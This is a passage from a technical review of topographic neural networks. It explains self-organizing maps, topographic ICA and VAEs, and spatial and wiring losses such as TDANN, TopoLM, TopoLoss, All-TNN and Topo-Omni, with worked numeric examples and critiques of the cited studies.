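mᵢ(t + 1) = mᵢ(t) + α(t) h(t) [x − mᵢ(t)], with h(t) = exp(−d² / 2σ(t)²).

Here α is the learning rate, d is the distance on the sheet between unit i and the winner, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The factor h equals 1 for the winner and falls towards zero as d increases.

Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 1 and the input is the single number 10. Three units in a row have prototypes of 6, 4 and 0, so the first one wins.

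| Distance from the winner | h | Share of the gap closed | Prototype before | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 30% | 4 | 5.82 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 7% | 0 | 0.68 |

A unit's prototype closes a share of its gap to the input that depends only on the unit's distance from the winner on the sheet. The prototype of a unit far from the winner on the sheet hardly moves, even if it is already close to the input. Adjacent units close similar shares of the gap at every step, so their prototypes end up alike.

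The neighbourhood starts wide, to arrange the sheet as a whole, and narrows later so that single units can specialize. If its width is zero from the start, only the winner moves, and the result is ordinary clustering with no order among the clusters. According to *Kohonen network*, an encyclopedia article, both schedules must be chosen carefully.

The usual measure of fit is the quantization error, the average distance between an input and the winning unit's prototype. It doesn't measure the map's order, because shuffling the finished prototypes among the positions leaves the error unchanged. Checking the order requires a separate measure, such as a smoothness score computed on the prototypes.

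### What a flat sheet preserves

A sheet has too few neighbouring positions to keep every neighbour relation in data of many dimensions. Take 64 data points that form a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, which has 144 pairs of adjacent points. An 8 × 8 sheet also has 64 positions but only 112 adjacent pairs, so any arrangement of the points must separate at least 32 pairs. For the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional cube on a 32 × 32 sheet, the loss is at least 3,136 of 5,120 pairs, or 61%.

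Kohonen's rule pulls the prototypes of neighbouring units together but does not push the prototypes of distant units apart. The sheet of units can therefore fold, so that two distant regions of it lie close together in the data space. On the finished map, neighbouring units are usually similar, but units far apart may be similar too.

A map with only four or nine units has little room for order and works much like a clustering method with that many clusters, while a large map can show gradual transitions. The result also depends on the starting prototypes. Kohonen originally proposed random ones, which can produce a rotated, mirrored or differently folded map in each run. Many researchers now spread the starting prototypes over the plane of the first two principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, which makes the result reproducible. However, in a comparison on one-dimensional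 maps, random starts did better when the data followed a strongly curved path.

### A map of a vision network's features

A self-organizing map can take the activation vectors of another network as its inputs. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 activations in the last layer before the output. They then fitted a map to these activations, keeping AlexNet's weights fixed. The map had 400 units on a 20 × 20 sheet, each with a prototype of 4,096 entries.

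The prototypes started on the plane of the first two principal components, and training went through all the photographs 100 times. The learning rate started at 0.3 and the neighbourhood width at 10, half the side of the sheet. Both shrink linearly under the published formulas, although the text calls the decay of the width exponential. At the start, a unit ten steps from the winner moved 18% of the way to the input. After 90 passes the width was down to 1 and the learning rate to 0.03, so even a unit adjacent to the winner moved only 1.8% of the way.

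Doshi and Konkle then tested the map with pictures from brain-imaging studies. They computed a unit's response to a picture as the dot product of the unit's prototype and the picture's activation vector. The first set showed 120 animals and 120 inanimate objects, half of each big in real life and half small. Units that preferred animals formed one large zone, and units that preferred objects formed another. This preference changed from the bottom of the sheet to the top, and the preference for small or big things changed from left to right.

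Neither pattern appeared in maps fitted to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, or in maps whose units had random prototypes. These controls show that the zones for animals and for size depend on what AlexNet learned. They are needed because a self-organizing map produces smooth zones of some kind from almost any data.

A "zone for animals" may still be a misleading name, because texture and coarse form are enough to produce nearly the whole pattern of preferences. Doshi and Konkle also used pictures that Konkle and two others had distorted for an earlier study, keeping the texture and coarse form of each object but making it unrecognizable to people. The preference maps for distorted and original pictures correlated at 0.93 for animals against objects and 0.85 for size.

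The map also had compact regions for faces and for scenes. To find them, Doshi and Konkle used 240 grey pictures in eight categories and computed for each unit

d′ = (mean response to the category − mean response to the rest) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two sets of responses. Every face picture activated the most face-selective unit more strongly than any other picture did, and the same held for buildings and the most scene-selective unit. Both units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 colour pictures.

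The face region lay mostly inside the animal zone and the scene region inside the object zone. Overlap was measured as the area under a curve that shows how quickly the two zones fill up as units are added in order of selectivity. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means complete overlap. For faces and the animal zone, the value was 0.88 with the first picture set and 0.73 with the second. For scenes and the object zone, it was 0.75 with the first set and 0.65 with the second.

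The p-values for these overlaps are less reliable than the overlaps themselves. Some are reported as below 10⁻⁵, but they come from 1,000 shuffles of the selectivity values, which cannot establish a p-value below about 0.001. Shuffling also destroys the smoothness that Kohonen's rule gives every map, and two unrelated smooth maps will often overlap more by chance than two shuffled ones. A fairer comparison would use random maps that are equally smooth.

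The human brain has three large zones, for big objects, small objects and animals of any size, while the map had four because it separated big animals from small ones. AlexNet's activation vectors have the same four-way division before any map is fitted to them, so the algorithm did not introduce it. The map also had a compact region for cars, which brain imaging has not found, and no clear region for bodies. When Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison, selectivity for bodies appeared in the same place as the selectivity for faces.

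Maps with two to three times as many units showed the same patterns, as did maps whose starting plane was derived from different images. The second check does not show whether a random start would also produce them. Versions of AlexNet trained without category labels gave similar but less clear-cut maps. Researchers disagree about whether such results help explain the cortex.

The 400 units on the sheet are new, each a weighted combination of the 4,096 original AlexNet units, which remain in arbitrary order.

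### Arranging the units of a trained network

To display the original units, each one needs a position. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) borrowed from the coloured scalp maps that neuroscientists often use to show brain recordings. They described each unit by its average activation for each group of inputs, minus its average over all the groups. In a classifier of handwritten digits, this gives each unit a profile of ten numbers, one for each digit. The aim is to place units with similar profiles close together and colour them by their response to one group, with red for above average and blue for below.

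They compared 11 ways of choosing positions for the 128 hidden units of a small network. One was a self-organizing map on a 12 × 12 sheet, where each unit took the position whose prototype was closest to its profile. Units that were active together ended up scattered over several regions, which is the folding problem again. The best pictures came from UMAP, a general method for drawing high-dimensional data in a plane, followed by a step that spread the points evenly over a round area. This combination also did best on a small convolutional network.

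"Best" here describes how the map looks. The scores measured how little a map changed when blurred or shrunk, and whether its colours formed a few large patches. They did not measure how many of a unit's true nearest neighbours ended up beside it, so a layout could in principle score well and still misplace many units.

Krug and colleagues tried the maps on several problems:

- **Wrong labels in the test data.** They relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of clothing images as trousers. The map for the misclassified "trousers" then closely resembled the one for correctly classified T-shirts.
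- **Wrong labels in the training data.** They relabelled 90% of the zeros as ones before training. Correctly and wrongly classified zeros then had very similar maps. But the same sign appears when a network simply cannot tell two classes apart, as with sneakers and ankle boots.
- **Possible bias.** In VGG16, a widely used image network, maps for the seven race categories of a face dataset were easier to tell apart than maps for random groups of faces. Krug and colleagues treat this as a reason to test later applications for bias, since it does not show that any of them is biased.
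- **Training over time.** They fixed the layout from the final state of a digit classifier and applied it to all 1,875 saved states. Shapes appeared after about 20 batches of images and changed little after about 500.

The researchers planted the two labelling errors, so they knew what to look for. The comparisons do not strictly need a layout. Similarities between the groups' average activation vectors do not depend on unit order, and a table of them would have revealed the mislabelled T-shirts too. The map also lets a person quickly see which units agree or differ. In the clothing example, it showed a white region of units whose activity hardly differed between groups, which may mean that the network had more units than it needed or that some never became active.

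Flat layouts can also hide structure. *TopoAct* (2019) instead draws a graph of clusters of activation vectors from the InceptionV1 classifier, using 300,000 images. The graphs contain branches and loops that are hard to detect with standard methods for projecting data onto a plane.

### Topographic independent component analysis

Other methods learn the features and their positions together. Ordinary independent component analysis (ICA) learns features but gives them no meaningful order. It describes each data vector as x = As, a sum of fixed features (the columns of A) with strengths sᵢ that should vary independently. On small patches of photographs, the features look like short edges.

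In practice the strengths are not fully independent. Two edge patterns can have uncorrelated strengths and still tend to be active on the same patches, because patches with more detail activate more patterns. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) uses this remaining dependence to arrange the patterns, placing those with correlated energies next to each other. The energy of a pattern is its squared strength, sᵢ².

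The model generates each strength in two stages:

sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ, with σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ).

The zᵢ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The uₖ are hidden variables, one per position on the sheet. h(i, k) is 1 if positions i and k are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and φ is a fixed function that keeps σᵢ positive. "Neighbours share variance" means that the spreads σᵢ of nearby units depend on many of the same uₖ. If each neighbourhood is a 3 × 3 square, two units side by side share six of their nine hidden variables, and two units three steps apart in a row share none.

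In the simplest case, two units have the same σ, equal to 1 on blank patches and 3 on busy ones, and both kinds of patch are equally common. The product of the two strengths averages zero because the signs of z₁ and z₂ are independent. The covariance of their energies equals the variance of σ², which is 16 because σ² is equally often 1 and 9. If one unit is strongly active, the other probably is too, but its sign is unpredictable.

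To fit the model, Hyvärinen and colleagues look for filters wᵢ, whose outputs wᵢᵀx estimate the strengths. They maximize an approximate likelihood, which for each patch is

Σⱼ G(Σᵢ h(i, j)(wᵢᵀx)²),

while keeping the outputs uncorrelated. The inner sum is the energy of one neighbourhood, and a suitable G is −√y. The square root is what groups the units. If two units with outputs of 1 belong to the same neighbourhood, that neighbourhood contributes −√2, or about −1.41. If they belong to separate neighbourhoods, the contributions add up to −2. Training therefore favours putting units that are active together in the same place. (Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the actual sums have more terms.)

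This differs from Kohonen's notion of similarity. In a self-organizing map, three perpendicular prototypes of equal length are all equally far apart, so distance gives no reason to put any two of them side by side. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, point out that energy correlations can order even these prototypes. A smoothness score based on ordinary correlations between activations would miss the order in this model, because those correlations are all zero, so the score would have to use squared activations. In a later extension, *Correlated topographic analysis*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2013) assume that neighbours have linear correlations as well as correlated energies.

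Hyvärinen and colleagues trained their model on 50,000 patches of wildlife photographs, each 16 × 16 pixels. Neighbouring patterns came to have similar orientations and locations but different phases, meaning that their light and dark bands were shifted. The total energy of a neighbourhood therefore changed little when an edge moved slightly, like the response of complex cells in the visual cortex. The layout also depended on the choice of neighbourhood. The fineness of the bands was an important factor with 3 × 3 squares, but orientation and location dominated with 5 × 5 squares. A cross-shaped neighbourhood of five units gave only weak order.

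They also applied the model to magnetic recordings from a person's head, arranging 20 components on a ring. Signals from biting ended up next to each other in practically every run, and signals from eye movements did in many runs. The heartbeat was beside the signal from a digital watch in the published run, but not consistently in others. An analyst should therefore rerun such a method several times before concluding that two neighbouring components are related.

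### The topographic variational autoencoder

Topographic ICA has one layer of linear filters. Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, built the same idea into a deep network. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that turns an input into a set of latent variables and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. The standard version assumes that the latent variables are independent before any input arrives. Keller and Welling instead compute them as

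t = (z − μ) / √(Wu²),

where z and u are vectors of Gaussian variables that the encoder estimates, μ is a learned constant, and each row of the matrix W adds up the squared entries of u in one unit's neighbourhood. The division and the square root apply to each entry separately.

Suppose two neighbours have entries of 1 and −1 in z − μ and draw on the same entries of u. Their activations are 5 and −5 if the squares of those entries of u sum to 0.04, and 0.5 and −0.5 if the squares sum to 4. The shared denominator makes both activations large or both small in magnitude without affecting their signs, as the shared σ does in topographic ICA.

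The model arranged its latent units by digit, slant and width when it was trained on handwritten digits with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods. Keller and Welling then divided the units into separate rings and trained on sequences in which an image gradually rotated, moved, or changed size or colour. In this version, W links each unit to the next position on the ring at the next time step, so that a change in the image should appear as a shift of activity around the ring.

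On sequences of simple shapes, the measured shift correlated perfectly with the change in the image when the model used a long enough stretch of each sequence. Without the link across time, the correlations were between 0.09 and 0.51, about as low as for an ordinary variational autoencoder. One can therefore use the layout to generate the next images in a sequence by encoding part of the sequence, shifting the activity by hand and decoding the result. But Keller and Welling built the shift into W, and the model needs input sequences that show the relevant change.

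In *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, Keller, Gao and Welling (2021) trained a topographic variational autoencoder with 4,096 latent units on a 64 × 64 sheet, using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer as input. Clusters of units selective for faces, bodies and places formed without category labels, and their sizes and relative positions were similar across four random starts. The topographic model used about 3.6 bits per dimension to encode the data, compared with 3.4 for an ordinary one after the same amount of training, so it fit the data slightly less well.

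### What a layout fitted afterwards can do

Positions that an analyst assigns after training are not part of the network's equations, so changing the layout changes neither the outputs nor the effect of deleting any given unit. For example, if the next layer combines 16 units that respond to dogs with 300 others scattered over the sheet, it still combines all 316 when the analyst draws the 16 side by side. A fitted layout therefore cannot make the network's processing more local. A high Moran's I on such a layout is not evidence of locality either, because the analyst did not fix the positions in advance.

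Learning features and layout together changes the features too, but only in the layer trained this way. The topographic autoencoder on top of AlexNet left AlexNet unchanged. Its encoder also connected every latent unit to every input feature, so neighbouring units had related activity but not short or local connections. Changing the main network's units requires a constraint, usually a spatial loss, while that network is being trained. Even then, the resulting regions may not be interpretable. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (Krug and Stober, 2019), a constraint made neighbouring filters similar, but features remained spread over too many regions, and inputs optimized to activate one region showed no interpretable pattern.

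A fitted layout is still an easy way to form hypotheses about a network that someone else has trained. For example, the analyst can ablate a patch of units with similar profiles and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen units. To check that the patch doesn't just reflect the choice of inputs, the analyst can fit the layout on half of the inputs and test whether neighbouring units still respond alike on the other half.

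Fitted layouts could also serve as a control in studies of topographic training. A network trained with a spatial loss will look far more orderly than an ordinary network whose units have random positions. If the ordinary network looks almost as orderly with fitted positions, the spatial loss has mainly determined where similar units sit. If a clear gap remains, the loss has probably changed how the units respond.

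## Training losses that make neighbouring units alike

Most spatial losses follow the same recipe. The researcher gives each unit of a layer a fixed position on a sheet, chooses a measure of how alike two units are, and adds a penalty that is high when units close together differ. The training objective becomes

L = L_task + Σₖ αₖ SLₖ.

L_task is the ordinary loss, such as next-word prediction error. SLₖ is the spatial loss of layer k, and αₖ is its weight. Since the units' positions stay fixed, training can reduce the spatial loss only by changing the units themselves.

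The extra loss term breaks the permutation symmetry of a hidden layer, so training favours arrangements that put similar units together. However, rotating a square sheet by quarter turns or reflecting it preserves every distance between units. If the loss depends on the units' positions only through these distances, each map has eight equally good versions, and chance determines which one appears.

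### TDANN: matching correlation to distance

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, applied this kind of loss to one layer of AlexNet. They gave its units random positions, which is harmless because the layer is fully connected, so any unit can learn any role. They had fitted a curve to recordings from a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, showing how the similarity of two cells' responses falls with the distance between them. The loss penalized the layer's units for departing from this curve.

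Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, extended the method to all but the first convolutional layer of the network ResNet-18. They compared two spatial losses. Both use the response correlation r of each pair of units and the inverse distance D = 1/(d + 1), where d is the pair's distance on the sheet:

SL_abs = the average of |r − D|, and SL_rel = 1 − corr(r, D).

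The absolute loss requires each correlation to equal the inverse distance D, while the relative loss only requires the two to rise and fall together. Suppose all the pairs in a small region are between 0.25 and 1 apart, so D runs from 0.8 down to 0.5. The absolute loss then reaches zero only if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.5. The relative loss can also reach zero with correlations from 0.3 down to 0, as long as they rise and fall with D. Margalit and colleagues found that the absolute loss forced correlations unnaturally high in layers with small sheets. At the same loss weight, maps of face selectivity had an average smoothness of 0.44 with the relative loss and 0.13 with the absolute loss. However, the two losses have different scales, so another weight might have narrowed the gap.

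Convolutional layers need special preparation because they use each filter at every place in the image. A unit is one filter at one place, so changing a unit's weights changes every other unit with that filter. Suppose filter A sits beside filter B in one part of the sheet and beside filter C in another. For neighbouring units to be alike in both places, A must resemble both B and C. If the units are arranged at random, nearly every filter is beside nearly every other filter somewhere, so neighbouring units can become alike across the sheet only if all the filters do.

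Margalit and colleagues therefore prepared the positions before the main training run:

1. Train the network on the task alone.
2. Place each unit according to the part of the image it responds to, which gives the sheet a coarse map of the visual field.
3. Show the network striped patterns, pick a random neighbourhood of the sheet and try 500 swaps of two units' positions, undoing any that increase the spatial loss. Repeat this for 10,000 neighbourhoods.
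4. Freeze the positions.
5. Replace all the network's weights with new random ones.
6. Train the network on the task and the spatial loss together, with a weight of 0.25 for each layer.

Step 5 erases what the filters had learned but keeps their arrangement. The arrangement is presumably useful because the same filters now tend to be neighbours all over the sheet.

The preparation probably accounts for some of the final order. In the layer corresponding to primary visual cortex, the full model's orientation maps had smoothness scores of 0.64 to 0.83. The same network trained without the spatial loss scored 0.28 to 0.39, while a network with random weights and unprepared positions scored 0.03 to 0.04. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* later reused the design with little change, keeping the relative loss, the weight of 0.25 and the other training settings.

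### TopoLM: the same idea in a language model

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, adapted the relative loss to a transformer similar in size to GPT-2 small. The model has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Each of these layers outputs 784 numbers, which fill a 28 × 28 sheet. The spatial loss of a layer is

SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists the correlations between pairs of units over a batch of text and d lists the inverses of their distances. The factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

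In an example with three units on a line, units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, units 2 and 3 of 0.6, and units 1 and 3 of 0.1. In the order 1, 2, 3, the inverse distances of these pairs are 1, 1 and ½. The correlation between the inverse distances and the three unit correlations is 0.96, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 0.96) = 0.02. In the order 1, 3, 2, the most similar pair is two steps apart, so the inverse distances are ½, 1 and 1. The correlation is then −0.72 and the loss is 0.86.

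| Order on the line | Pair at the two ends | corr(r, d) | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 3 (correlation 0.1) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 and 3 (correlation 0.6) | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 and 2 (correlation 0.8) | −0.72 | 0.86 |

Training cannot move the units, so a layer that starts in the order 1, 3, 2 has to change their responses. If units 2 and 3 gradually exchange responses, the loss falls to 0.02 and the layer still contains the same three responses, so in this small case the spatial loss only changes which unit has which response. In a layer of 784 units, a flat sheet usually cannot fit all the correlations, so the loss also favours changes to the set of responses.

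The correlation corr(r, d) is the smoothness score described earlier, except that it uses inverse distances. A high smoothness score in a network trained this way therefore mainly confirms that the optimization worked. Moran's I for a preference such as verbs over nouns is a more independent check, because the loss contains no information about word classes.

For each batch, Rathi and colleagues compute the loss on five random neighbourhoods per layer rather than on the whole layer. Each neighbourhood extends five steps from its centre in every direction, including diagonally, so it has at most 121 units and 7,260 pairs, compared with 306,936 pairs in the layer. By the end of training, the spatial loss summed over all the layers was 0.108, and the task loss was 3.075. The spatial loss averaged 0.0045 for each of the 24 sheets, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between similarity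 and inverse distance within the neighbourhoods. Even with a weight of 2.5, it made up only about 8% of the objective at that point.

Each layer has its own random assignment of units to positions. The assignments differ because the residual stream carries the same channels through every layer. If each channel also kept the same position on every sheet, the model could form one smooth pattern early on and pass it along, which would satisfy the spatial loss in later layers without any further organization. When Rathi and colleagues trained a version with the same positions in every layer, a single pattern did spread through the whole network. With shuffled positions, channels that are neighbours in one layer may be far apart in the next, so a pattern that is smooth on one sheet is scrambled on another and each layer has to develop its own map.

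### TopoLoss: comparing the weights with a blurred copy

A spatial loss can also use the weights instead of the activations. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) introduced TopoLoss, which treats a layer's weights as a stack of images. For example, a layer with 3,072 units fits on a 48 × 64 sheet. Each input to the layer has one weight to each unit, so each input's 3,072 weights form one image on the sheet. TopoLoss shrinks each image by a factor of 3 in both directions, enlarges it to its original size and measures the cosine similarity between the original and this blurred copy. The loss is the negative of the average similarity, so it is lowest when blurring leaves the images unchanged.

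For example, blurring a row of six units might replace each group of three weights with its average. The weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 would be unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the loss is −1. The weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 would become ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓, so the similarity is ⅓ and the loss is −⅓.

Six weights of 1 would also give the lowest possible loss of −1. Identical units therefore minimise TopoLoss on its own, and only the task loss keeps the units different. Identical units do not minimise the relative loss in TDANN and TopoLM, which is low only when distant pairs within a neighbourhood are less similar than close ones.

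In convolutional networks, TopoLoss assigns one position to each filter, whereas TDANN assigns a separate position to each filter at each place in the image. The TopoLoss sheet therefore has no map of the visual field. But each filter has only one set of neighbours, which rules out conflicts between sets, so the positions don't have to be arranged before training. Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to ResNets, a vision transformer and two small language models.

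Ranka and colleagues also call their penalty TopoLoss, but it has a different formula, the sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over adjacent units i and j, where wᵢ is unit i's weight vector. This is probably the simplest spatial loss. Its drawback is that halving all the weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the units any more alike in direction, whereas cosine similarity stays the same. The penalty's strength also depends on the size of a network's weights, and Ranka and colleagues propose a rule for adjusting α to weight size when comparing models.

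### All-TNN: separate weights at every location

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) removed the shared filters. Each unit of their all-topographic neural network (All-TNN) receives input from a small patch of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. The network arranges the channels at each image location as a square of units on the sheet, so a layer with 4 × 4 locations and 9 channels becomes a 12 × 12 sheet, in which each 3 × 3 square receives input from the same patch.

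The spatial loss is the average cosine distance between each unit's weights and those of the units to its right and below it. This also covers the neighbours to the left and above, since the distance is the same in both directions. The sheet wraps around, so the last column is next to the first and no unit lies at an edge. A control that compared each unit with all eight of its neighbours produced similar but smoother maps.

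Every unit learns independently when the weight α is zero, while an extremely large α would give every unit on the sheet nearly the same filter. Lu and colleagues measured smoothness as the reciprocal of the spatial loss and found values of about 0.34 for α = 0, 1.4 for α = 1, 17 for α = 10 and 364 for α = 100. The networks with α = 0 trained on the same photographs but developed salt-and-pepper maps, so learning from natural images was not enough to produce smooth maps in this architecture.

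The balance between the two losses varies across the sheet, and neighbouring units stay different where variety helps the task most. Units near the centre kept varied filters, while those near the edges became more alike. Neither the architecture nor the spatial loss favours the centre, so Lu and colleagues suspected that the useful parts of the photographs were in the middle. When they trained a network on images shifted 30 pixels down and to the right, the region of varied filters shifted too.

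### Activations or weights

Similar weights and similar activations often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Lu and colleagues chose to make neighbouring units' weights similar, rather than their activations, because units for different features can have correlated activity if the features tend to occur together. For example, a unit for waves and a unit for surfboards may be active on the same photographs, so placing them side by side could satisfy an activation loss. Lu and colleagues argue that similar weights ensure similar features and also produce correlated activity. They found this correlated activity in their networks.

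Units with similar weights can have negatively correlated activations. For example, the weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the first input is always 1 and only the second varies, one unit's activation rises whenever the other's falls, so their correlation is −1. Conversely, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but the units' activations are identical if the two inputs are always equal. Weight similarity is a more reliable guide to function when the inputs vary by similar amounts and are not strongly correlated.

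A weight loss on layer 6 directly changes only that layer's weights, while an activation loss on layer 6 also sends gradients back through layers 1 to 5, because they help determine the activations. An activation loss also depends on the data, so units that are neatly ordered for one kind of text might be less so for another. A weight loss needs no data and can take little compute. Deb and colleagues report that TopoLoss adds only 1–2% overhead to training.

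*Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (2025) compared convolutional networks trained to give neighbouring units similar weights with ones trained to give them similar activations. Units with similar activations ended up closer together under the weight constraint, even though the activation constraint targets that similarity directly. Activations also varied more under the weight constraint, which suggests that the units stayed more sensitive to differences between inputs. This is the most direct evidence in favour of constraining weights, but it comes from one kind of network, and there is no obvious way to make two such different penalties equally strong.

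### Near neighbours or all pairs

A loss that compares all pairs of units on a sheet tends to gather similar units into a single cluster. Suppose a sheet has two patches of face units, 20 steps apart. Every pair with one unit in each patch has a high correlation but a low inverse distance, which increases the loss. Merging the patches would remove this mismatch. TopoLM only compares units within neighbourhoods at most 11 units wide, so its loss doesn't include these pairs and both patches can remain.

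The table shows the TopoLM loss for two hypothetical maps of a row of 24 units, with 1/(d + 1) as the inverse distance. Each unit prefers an angle, and the correlation between two units is the cosine of the difference between their angles. In the first map, the preferred angle changes by 7.5° from each unit to the next, so no preference is repeated. In the second, it changes by 30°, so each preference appears twice, 12 units apart.

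| Map | Loss over all pairs | Loss within any five adjacent units |
|---|---|---|
| Each preference appears once | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Each preference appears twice | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The all-pairs loss is clearly lower for the map without repetition, while the local loss is slightly lower for the map with repetition. This difference matters for models of the brain because orientation maps in the visual cortex repeat many times and some categories have several patches.

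TDANN, TopoLM and Topo-Omni compare pairs of units only within neighbourhoods. Margalit and colleagues based the width of their neighbourhoods on how far sideways connections reach in the macaque cortex, scaled up for humans. Rathi and colleagues used neighbourhoods to avoid long-distance constraints and save computation. They noticed that changing the size or number of neighbourhoods had little effect on task performance or their measures of topography. But they do not report a run with the loss computed over whole layers, and the case against all-pairs losses is based more on reasoning like the above than on experiments.

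The losses used in All-TNN and by Ranka and colleagues are even more local, because they compare only adjacent units. They also allow several clusters, but they don't reward differences between units a few steps apart, so the size of a cluster depends on how strongly the task loss counteracts the smoothing.

### One sheet for the whole model

The models described so far have a separate sheet for each layer, so a map cannot continue from one layer to the next. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) built Topo-Omni, which has a single sheet for all its layers. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that processes video, sound and text. It has a 32-layer vision encoder, a 32-layer audio encoder and a 36-layer language module.

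A square matrix W, inserted after each layer, maps the layer's activations onto a rectangular piece of the sheet. The pseudo-inverse of W then maps them back into the model. W is initially the identity matrix plus very small random numbers, so the model's behaviour hardly changes at the start. The pieces from successive layers lie next to each other. The vision and audio parts are side by side, with the language part above them.

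The loss has the same form as TopoLM's, with a weight of 20. Each training step uses 100 random neighbourhoods, which may cross the borders between layers or between the vision, audio and language parts. The loss can therefore pull together units for related sights and sounds across a border. The model was trained on 4,364 videos to reproduce the original model's captions for them. This kept it close to its original behaviour while the spatial loss rearranged its activations.

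Starting from a pretrained model avoids having to train a capable one from scratch, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If W is invertible, mapping activations onto the sheet and back returns them unchanged, whatever the values in W. Training can therefore reduce the spatial loss by adjusting W alone, without affecting what the rest of the model computes. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no measurable loss in task performance, but this does not show that the original layers now work more locally. Topo-Omni partly resembles a layout fitted after training, but its activations pass through the sheet, so changing a patch of the sheet changes the model's output.

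Topo-Omni also has a residual stream, so similar patterns in the maps of successive layers may come partly from the copying that Rathi and colleagues prevented by shuffling. A local loss would not penalize this repetition, because it compares only units that are close together.

### How strong the loss should be

Increasing the coefficient α on the spatial loss makes neighbouring units more alike, even where the task needs them to differ. Suppose two neighbouring units have one weight each, x and y. The task loss is (x − 1)² + (y + 1)², so the task alone would set them to 1 and −1. The spatial loss is (x − y)². Minimizing the task loss plus α times the spatial loss gives x = 1/(1 + 2α) and y = −x. The weights are 0.83 and −0.83 with α = 0.1, 0.33 and −0.33 with α = 1, and 0.05 and −0.05 with α = 10.

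The weight of the spatial loss also affects topography in trained networks. In the experiments by Ranka and colleagues, with a weight of 0.1, the units most active for a class were only 0.7% closer together than with no penalty, a difference within the range of chance. The orientation and category maps in TDANN were absent without the spatial loss, clear at intermediate weights and degraded at high ones. Rathi and colleagues report that weights lower than theirs produced too little topography, while higher ones harmed both task performance and the formation of meaningful representations. In All-TNN, the clusters of units with similar preferences grew with α.

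Deb and colleagues suggest that a very high weight on the loss could produce a single cluster, leaving the network little capacity to learn. This is plausible for TopoLoss, since identical units satisfy it completely. With a relative loss, units would probably remain different, but their correlations would have to follow distance on the sheet so closely that the network would lose useful responses that do not fit a flat arrangement.

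The published weights cannot be compared directly:

| Model | What the loss compares | Which units it compares | Sheets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN | Activations | Pairs within a neighbourhood | One per layer | 0.25 |
| TopoLM | Activations | Pairs within five neighbourhoods per layer | One per layer | 2.5 |
| TopoLoss | Weights | Each unit with its blurred surroundings | One per layer | 0.5 to 50 |
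| All-TNN | Weights | Adjacent units | One per layer | 1, 10 or 100 |
| Topo-Omni | Activations | Pairs within 100 neighbourhoods | One for the model | 20 |

TDANN's formula lacks TopoLM's factor of ½, so its loss weight of 0.25 corresponds to 0.5 in TopoLM. TopoLM sums the loss over its layers, while Topo-Omni averages it over neighbourhoods from the whole model, so the same weight has less effect in Topo-Omni.

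The right weight also depends on the task. Margalit and colleagues mainly trained TDANN with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph without using labels. When they instead trained it to classify labelled objects, with the same spatial weight of 0.25, the category patches did not form, and the average smoothness of the face maps fell from 0.44 to 0.09. The labelled task may have needed a higher weight, or its features may be harder to arrange on a flat sheet. They chose 0.25 by comparing the resulting maps with brain measurements, so it is not necessarily the best value for a network with a different purpose.

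## Penalties on connection length and restrictions to local wiring

A spatial loss makes neighbouring units similar regardless of how long their connections are. Researchers can also constrain the connections themselves, either by penalizing long ones or by leaving them out of the architecture. This more directly follows the wiring-economy hypothesis, which treats similar neighbours as a consequence of short wiring. Lee and DiCarlo also wanted to model wiring cost, but they approximated it by the similarity of units' responses, because correlations between cells in the visual cortex fall with distance. This approximation is valid only if short wiring and similar neighbours occur together.

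### The wiring penalty

The basic penalty multiplies the size of every weight by the length of its connection and adds up the results:

C = Σ |w| d.

Training then minimizes L_task + λC, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length d of a connection is the distance between the two units it joins.

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, stacked in three rows with a left and a right position in each. The rows are 1 apart and the positions are 3 apart. If length is horizontal plus vertical distance, a vertical connection between neighboring rows has length 1, and one that crosses between left and right has length 4. Hidden unit P starts on the left and Q on the right, although P connects mostly to the right-hand input and output, and Q connects only to the left-hand ones.

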